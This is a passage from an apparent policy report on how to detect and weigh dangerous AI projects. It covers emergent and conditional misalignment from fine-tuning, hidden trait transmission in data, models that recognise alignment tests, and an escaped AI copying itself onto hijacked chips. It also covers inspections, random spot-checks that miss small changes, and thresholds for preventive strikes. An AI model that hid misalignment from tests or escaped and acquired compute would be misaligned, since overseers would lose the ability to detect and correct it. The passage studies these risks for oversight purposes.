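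In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made models misaligned, while correct advice did not. Misalignment appeared even when only part of the training data was faulty (25% of the health answers or 75% of the code). Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

It is harder to say how often this would happen by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five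 of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Large models seem more susceptible to insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. But small models can become misaligned too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

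The source of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that an AI had generated from the same material did. A small group that collects ordinary web pages is therefore probably safer than one that saves money by having another model write its examples. Checking those examples may not be enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model's number sequences could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

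A group that tested its model might still miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22% of the time when instructed to format its answer like code. Even 5% insecure code had some effect. Models trained only on insecure code still showed this conditional misalignment after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. The educational control data had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it also misbehaved when the test questions resembled its training requests.

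A small company could therefore fine-tune a model on carelessly generated code, see nothing wrong in a standard test, and then use it for programming, where the misalignment would appear. An outsider would be even less likely to notice. Such a model would not necessarily be very dangerous, though. These experiments mostly recorded what models said, and a chatbot's open praise of Nazis doesn't suggest a concealed plan. The danger depends on how capable the model was before anyone modified it.

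### How compute limits erode

The threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability will also let small actors train more capable models from scratch. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, cite evidence of about this rate between 2012 and 2023, which amounts to a halving every eight months. At that rate,

months until the requirement falls by a factor of k = 8 × log2(k).

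The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 27 months and a hundredfold in about 53. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would need 10^25 by early 2029 and 10^24 by the middle of 2031. The cluster needed for a 290-day training run would shrink from 10,000 H100s to 1,000 and then to 100, which is far too few for satellites to find.

More recent models suggest that training efficiency has kept improving. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) took less than a quarter as much compute to train as the original GPT-4 (2023), yet scored 141 on an overall capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. This is consistent with the older rate but doesn't confirm it, because the newer model was also much more capable.

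Differences between developers can matter more than the average trend. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored 146 after about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Grok 4, released five months earlier, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have prohibited Grok 4 and allowed DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored about the same. The real gap in compute may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer can train a model on a larger model's answers without counting the compute used to produce them.

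More efficient methods help only the people who know them. A developer that keeps a discovery secret delays its spread. But a good idea, unlike model weights, may fit in a sentence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways such knowledge could leak, including casual conversations and conference talks.

Counting AI chips would also miss people who use other hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis of enforcement. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on such cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

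### How far open-weight models lag

Most small actors don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can download the best open-weight one. They then trail the frontier by the lag between open and closed models, which recent estimates put at four to seven months.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
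| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI figures are the time between the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and the releases of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the American models CAISI considered similar.

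Estimates of how far open models lag behind the leading models depend partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. All these estimates leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

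### Are small actors too weak to matter?

A lag of several months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattack than the strongest closed American models, and AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

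A security fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A defender who finds a flaw months before an attacker may therefore still have to get the fix to users before the attacker exploits it.

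Hardware is another constraint, because one copy of a model is much less threatening than thousands working together. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with 22 billion active parameters, an H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would produce about 2,300 tokens per second. Ten thousand copies each writing 50 tokens per second would then need about 220 chips, which would have cost around $7 million in 2025. Frontier models may be larger and need several times as many chips. The price would deter a hobbyist and most criminals, but a wealthy group could afford it, and the cluster would still be too small to stand out in a satellite image.

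AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither open model completed the attack, but at these prices an attacker can afford to try many real targets in search of a badly defended one.

Evidence from Britain partly tests the optimistic case. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models. The agency said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

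The NCSC's account supports the claim that small actors still trail well-prepared defenders. It also shows that they can do more damage without catching up, because AI makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency did not separate open models from resold access, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from open models. This matters for detection because a company can identify and block a customer who resells its model, but nobody has that control over a downloaded copy.

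Defenders' advantage in computing may not extend to biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Even if Britain's computer networks withstand attack, a group like Aum Shinrikyo could use an older model to help plan a biological attack, against which stronger AI offers less protection.

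### Copies without a project

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of unrelated people in many countries may have copies. Some modify the model, and a few share their versions. If 5,000 groups fine-tuned the same model and one in a thousand accidentally made it misaligned, there would be about five misaligned versions, and the original developer might not know that any of the groups existed.

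Once an open model is released, destroying one copy would leave the others untouched. The publisher is easy to identify, but stopping it after release would achieve little, and its own version may be safe. An observer who expects a model to be dangerous in other people's hands therefore has to judge it before release, while there is still only one project to assess.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that monitoring AI systems in use is difficult because an inspector would have to know about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This approach cannot work for models whose weights have been published.

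Cloud companies could still help, because many small groups rent chips from them. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require these companies to check who their customers are. Such checks would narrow the search for a dangerous user, but a company can't tell from a name and a payment record what a customer is training a model to do. The checks would also miss anyone who owned a suitable server.

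### An AI system running without permission

From a distance, an AI system that escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto other computers would look much like a criminal group's AI agents. It could run on rented or hijacked chips in several countries, and its network traffic might be similar. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose AI had attacked it. Even an investigator who found the computer might have trouble telling whether the system was still following its owner's instructions.

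Unlike a project run by people, an escaped AI system would have no employees to blow the whistle and no recruitment to monitor. It would still need computing power, so it would have to earn or steal money, or break into other people's machines, any of which could leave records. If it came from a closed model, the developer might also notice the weights being copied. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 235 billion parameters fill 470 gigabytes, and a transfer that large would stand out to a company that monitors its outgoing traffic. An open-weight model would not have to steal its weights, because it could download them.

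The skill an attack required might be another clue to its source. If no open-weight model could have carried it out, investigators could concentrate on the few developers with more capable systems, their customers, and anyone who might have stolen the weights. This clue would lose its value within months, as open models caught up and the same attack could have come from almost anyone.

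## Would inspections settle the question?

No inspector can visit everyone who has downloaded a model. Proposals for inspection focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips, because these have an address and an owner who can let inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls such methods access-dependent because the suspected country has to approve them. If it does, an observer could find out what the chips are doing, which satellite pictures and sales records do not show.

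### Six ways to check a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Each would be enough to check compliance if fully built, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | unsolved technical problems, and the chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
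| Network taps | devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | power meters and similar instruments measure total activity, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | unsolved technical problems, and the need for a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations in confidence | depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
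| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | depends on how well staff lie |
| National intelligence | agencies use agents, hacking and intercepted messages | hard for third parties to check |

The last three rely on people and could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three until researchers solve many engineering problems.

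*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues also published in July 2025, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. States can already verify some agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project. They cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. This would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and a jointly checked facility that analyses the results without exposing secrets. Even then, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify, partly because armies do not want rivals examining their weapons. These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

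### One training run, step by step

Suppose a country declares that one of its companies will train a model with 10^26 FLOP, using 20,000 of the 25,000 H100s at a named data centre. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run would take about 145 days. Inspectors could check the declaration as follows.

1. Before and during training, the company hands over digital fingerprints of its code, data and successive versions of the model. Inspectors cannot read the files from the fingerprints, but can tell if anyone changes them later.
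2. Network taps record the traffic between the chips. Inspectors choose stretches of the run at random and repeat them to see whether they get the declared result.
3. Inspectors run the agreed safety tests on the finished model, after confirming that its fingerprint matches.
4. They account for the other 5,000 chips, which could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 145 days. If the company says they were serving customers, their power use and traffic should fit that.
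5. They look for undeclared data centres elsewhere in the country. Here the inspectors depend mainly on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

The second step can be fairly cheap. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes sampling records at random and examining them on computers with no outside connection. If a company falsified a share f of the run and inspectors repeated n randomly chosen segments, their chance of catching it would be

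1 − (1 − f)^n.

If inspectors divided the run into 10,000 segments of 10^22 FLOP each and repeated 300 chosen at random, they would use 3% of the original computing. They would have a 95% chance of catching a company that had falsified 1% of the segments, or 10^24 FLOP, which is the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an entire training run. If the company had falsified only one segment, the chance would fall to 3%, yet one segment is enough computing to repeat the earlier example of fine-tuning an open model roughly 28,000 times. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect a large secret training run, but they would usually miss a small change to a model's behaviour.

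These figures assume that an honest segment always gives the same result when repeated, and that nobody has designed the code or data to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list such deception as an unsolved problem.

### What the inspectors could certify

If every step went well, the inspectors could certify that the chips were there and did the declared work, and that the model got certain scores on certain tests. Baker and colleagues caution that somebody still has to work out whether the rules being checked address the underlying danger. A misaligned model may recognise an alignment test, so a verified score doesn't prove that the model is aligned. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies whose models behaved alike only while someone was checking, could both pass all five steps.

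Inspections would reveal more about recklessness. Records of a training run show which tests the developer carried out, when, and whether it kept training after a failed test. A developer could not easily claim later to have run a test it had skipped.

Even if a developer willingly shares its records, they may not settle the question. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. Readers have to trust METR about what that material shows.

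### Can threats produce transparency?

Inspections can begin only if rivals let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them. MIRI considers this circular, because without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI adds that information obtained by coercion needs the closest scrutiny before anyone trusts it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with whatever states can find out and do on their own, and grow into a system of inspections. They doubt that states will accept intrusive monitoring unless something forces them to.

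A state could also avoid this circularity by making a refusal of inspections the red line, since it always knows when a rival has turned its inspectors away. But the threat would then apply to every project that refuses, and it would target the right ones only if dangerous projects refuse much more often than harmless ones.

### Is refusal evidence of danger?

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's refusal to allow inspections as strong evidence if the rival also hardens its project and ignores several rounds of escalation. Nuclear non-proliferation provides a precedent. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in that field may presume an uncooperative state is breaking the rules. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have promised to accept inspections. No state has made that promise about AI, so refusing inspections would not break an agreement.

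States also have good reasons to refuse inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2020 argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself endanger the state that provides it. An inspector who records a data centre's power supply and cooling, for example, also learns what to bomb. The problem is especially serious under MAIM, because the state asking to inspect is the one threatening sabotage.

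Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows that inspections can be used for spying, and that obstructing them doesn't prove a country is hiding weapons. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting its weapons. Iraq had long obstructed those teams, which looked like proof that it was hiding an arsenal. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

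How much we can infer from a refusal depends on what the inspection would expose. Suppose 10% of a rival's secret projects are dangerous, and the rival would refuse ordinary inspections of 90% of the dangerous projects and 60% of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 10% to only 14%. Now suppose inspectors can check a data centre without learning its secrets, so the rival refuses for only 10% of harmless projects but still for 90% of dangerous ones. A refusal then raises the probability to 50%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that better protection for secrets would make refusals more informative as well as less common. Harack and colleagues recommend, among other practices, keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites, which would remove one innocent reason to refuse.

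### Why monitoring must improve during a pause

An inspection regime that works on its first day may become inadequate later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later makes faster progress. If it started in month 24, it would need only 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

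Gan calls this catch-up time, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research, the response window. If monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, and the window lasts w months, then

chance of catching the cheat in time = 1 − e^(−m × w).

In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and both race. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. That requires m × w to be at least 0.383.

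Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, it can afford at most one finding every 18 months on average. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence | Can the agreement hold? |
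|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | no |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then, less of the pause remains than a cheater would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before being overtaken. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. So does giving the follower as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

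These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman say transparency can cause. Including that harm would probably make the dates earlier. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. The tendency for growing computing power to shorten the window is more reliable than the dates, since it appeared in every variation that started with a window.

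For someone trying to identify a dangerous project, the 32% matters more than the 18.9 months. A country that expects to be caught about a third of the time may decide that cheating is not worthwhile, but if it cheats anyway, it will succeed about two-thirds of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than three times what the countries would pay for even on the first day.

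### Plan A and the verified pause

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the most detailed proposal for a verified pause, *AI 2040 Plan A*, in July 2026. They present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure. All new training then stops for a time, probably with inspectors checking that chips run only finished models. Training later resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms. In the scenario, the two countries pause again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

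Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how each side would check the other. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI had traced only 78% to an owner by July 2026, but governments could demand the manufacturers' customer records. The untraced 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted then would be about 300,000, within the range that a member of the MIRI team guessed would escape its draft treaty.

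According to the AI Futures Project, a country that hid that 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's agreement breaks down much sooner, partly because the computing power of Gan's cheat doubles every six months. Under Plan A, new chips go to audited sites, so a hidden stock could not grow that way. But the hidden project could also use published algorithms, and a cheat that learns quickly from others needs fewer chips.

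The audited chips are also a risk if the agreement collapses. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares them to "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly use them for the research that the agreement had held back. One remedy would be to limit computing power, which would also be easier to enforce.

Plan A would keep AI systems in guarded data centres, watched by other AIs and people, until researchers can establish that the systems are aligned. Inspectors would not need to establish alignment in the meantime, but auditors would have to confirm that the guards and monitors were working, which is closer to what an inspection can establish.

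### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

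Anthropic has already begun a voluntary version. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access like an employee's. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and says they should hold no equity in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this kind of access. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model shortly before its release. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also wants to examine whether a company's monitoring covers every place the company uses a model.

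The two designs would reveal different things.

| | Plan A | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | auditors from the rival country | independent specialists |
| Location of chips | almost all chips in both countries | not the main purpose |
| Training methods | published for everyone | seen in confidence by the evaluators |
| Model's behaviour | watched at audited sites | examined during training, testing and internal use |
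| What remains unseen | projects using hidden chips | projects outside the scheme, and anything a company withholds |
| When it could start | after a treaty and one to two years of technical work | already under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |

Plan A's estimate of one to two years is considerably more optimistic than Harack and colleagues' five, though the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A a year later. The cost does not seem prohibitive. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, and say it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

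Embedded evaluators are better placed to notice a misaligned or reckless project early. They can see a worrying result during training and ask the staff what they did about it. But they can work only where a developer admits them, and the terms vary. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Their access is limited to agreed areas, though they may tell the public what the limits were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but points out that Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's.

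Legislation could make such terms uniform, at least in the United States. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Even with such a law, a Chinese government trying to judge an American project would still see only what the evaluators could publish, and would have to decide whether to believe specialists the company had invited.

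Inspectors would have much more evidence if AI companies were totally transparent about their research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, argues that publishing everything about how a model was trained would make it much harder for a company to give the model secret loyalties. The author doubts this will happen, because companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author instead expects governments to settle for a more limited system of independent audits, and describes METR's job as building the prototype for it.

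## How should false alarms be weighed against missed threats?

Even with good inspections, a government can usually only estimate the probability that a rival's project is dangerous. How much evidence it should require before acting depends on how harmful a false alarm and a missed threat would each be.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a project will cause a loss L if nobody intervenes. Intervening costs C and has a chance q of averting the loss. A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. If it intervenes, it pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − q)L, because the intervention may fail. Intervening is therefore better when

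C + p(1 − q)L < pL, or p > C / (qL).

If L is 100 and C is 20, the threshold is 40% for an intervention with a 50% chance of success, and 22% for one with a 90% chance. A less effective intervention needs stronger evidence because C is the same but the expected benefit is smaller. An air strike might destroy a data centre but leave copies of the model's weights elsewhere, so its chance of success could be low even if every bomb hit its target.

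L should include only harm that would not have happened anyway. If a second project would cause the same catastrophe a year later, stopping the first one delays the catastrophe by a year, which helps mainly if somebody uses that time to make the second project safer.

### What belongs in the cost

War is the largest item in C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, which they define as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. An attack might not start a war, so the government should multiply the damage from a war by the probability that the attack starts one. On the scale used above, a 10% chance of a war with damage of 80 adds 8 to C.

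Stopping a harmless project also loses any benefits it would have produced, such as medical discoveries or economic growth. This loss occurs only in a false alarm. If it accounts for 5 of the 20 units, the threshold for an intervention that works half the time falls from 40% to 36%.

An attack also sets a precedent that other governments could cite to justify attacks on weaker evidence, perhaps against the first attacker's own laboratories. Developers who fear an attack may also skip safety tests to save time. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition fiercer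 and less stable. These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, but they give a reason to count a faster race among the harms of attacking.

A government may also leave out costs that fall on other people. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent someone else's. Such a state would count losing its monopoly as part of L, although the rest of the world might welcome that loss.

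### Two dangerous projects among 200

Suppose the world has 200 advanced AI projects and two of them are dangerous. An intelligence agency has a method that flags 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. On average, the method will flag 1.8 of the two dangerous projects and 9.9 of the 198 harmless ones, or about 12 in all. Only about 15% of the flagged projects are dangerous, because harmless projects are far more common. That is below both thresholds calculated above, so the government should not attack on this evidence alone.

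A second sign as good as the first would help a great deal if the two were fully independent, meaning that a harmless project that shows the first sign is no more likely than any other harmless project to show the second. The table compares this with a case in which, half the time, the second sign merely repeats the first.

| Evidence required | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
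|---|---|---|---|
| one sign | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| two signs, the second repeating the first half the time | 1.7 | 5.2 | 25% |
| two independent signs | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |

If the two signs are independent, the government has enough evidence to act under either threshold. But requiring both signs raises the chance of missing a dangerous project from 10% to 19%.

In practice, warning signs are rarely independent, because they often have a common cause. A large cloud company buys many chips, uses a lot of electricity and hires AI researchers, all because it is large. A developer worried about theft may both fortify its buildings and turn inspectors away. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant. An analyst who multiplied the odds for each of these signs as if they were independent would become very confident that a harmless project was dangerous.

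Nobody knows the base rate either, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If 20 of the 200 projects were dangerous, a project flagged once would have a 67% chance of being dangerous. MIRI, which treats every sufficiently large project as unsafe, would expect few false alarms. Much of the disagreement over how much evidence to demand is about the base rate.

### When any of several observers may act

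Several governments might be able to stop the same project, and each would make its own estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone. If five observers each have a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one condemns it is

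1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

Among the 198 harmless projects, at least one observer would condemn about 45.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every observer wants the common good and makes an unbiased estimate of the value of acting, with some random error. Even so, the person with the most favourable estimate acts, and that estimate is likely to be too high. One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. This set off Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

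Observers can avoid the curse by voting or sharing their evidence. The table shows what five observers would do under different rules if each caught 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly condemned 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Chance of acting against a harmless project | Chance of acting against a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| any one may act | 23% | over 99.9% |
| three of the five must agree | 0.1% | 99% |
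| all five must agree | almost zero | 59% |

A majority vote does very well here. If the vote had to be unanimous, one mistaken member could protect a dangerous project, a problem that Bostrom and colleagues compare to the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. But these figures also assume that errors are independent. If all five governments relied on the same faulty report, they would all make the same mistake, and voting would not help.

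If rivals cannot consult each other, each can still ask why nobody else has acted, and demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues find that a person deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero, but when four people decide separately, each should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds the typical error in their estimates.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from dissidents, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that society may already have discouraged dissent too much. The objection is weaker for attacks on AI projects,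 because a mistaken attack is irreversible and can kill people and start a war.

### The value of waiting

Waiting for more evidence can often be better than choosing immediately between attacking and doing nothing. Take the project with two overlapping signs, which is 25% likely to be dangerous, and suppose an attack now has a 90% chance of success. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 25. Attacking now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 100 = 22.5, so it is slightly better than doing nothing.

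Now suppose that in six months the government will get an independent test result that catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It decides to attack only if the project fails the test. By then, an attack would have only a 60% chance of success. The expected cost of waiting is the sum of these outcomes:

- the project is dangerous and fails the test (22.5% likely), at an average cost of 60;
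- the project is harmless but fails the test (3.75% likely), at a cost of 20;
- the project is dangerous but passes (2.5% likely), at a cost of 100.

The total is about 16.8, so waiting is clearly better even though a later attack is less likely to work. Waiting remains better as long as the later attack would have at least a 34% chance of success.

Waiting becomes a mistake if the chance of successful preemption falls too far. The developer might move the project underground or copy its weights to other sites, or the AI system might become able to defend itself. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, whereas Cold War rivals had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and set up communication channels.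 He fears that the pressure to strike first on incomplete information could become overwhelming.

Brundage adds that governments may perceive time as short when it isn't. An adviser who says "now or never" is claiming that q will fall quickly, and a government should demand evidence for that claim as well as for the danger.

Less drastic steps can begin while the government waits. Suppose demanding an inspection does 1 unit of harm and has a 10% chance of averting a loss of 100. The threshold is then 1 / (0.1 × 100) = 10%, so the 15% probability from a single flag would justify the demand but not an attack.

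### If the loss is human extinction

Some people would object that 100 is far too small for L. Suppose a dangerous project would kill all eight billion people, attacking it would start a war that killed ten million, and the attack had a 50% chance of success. The threshold would be 10 million / (0.5 × 8 billion), or 0.25%. If L also included everyone who might have been born later, almost any suspicion would meet the threshold.

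This argument would justify more attacks than most of its supporters would want. In the example of 200 projects, each has a 1% chance of being dangerous before anyone examines it. A government with a threshold of 0.25% would therefore attack every untested project, including its own, without looking for evidence. It would spare only projects that had passed the agency's test, which are about 0.1% likely to be dangerous.

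James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, makes a similar reply. He compares such reasoning to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if people may attribute any power to AGI that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

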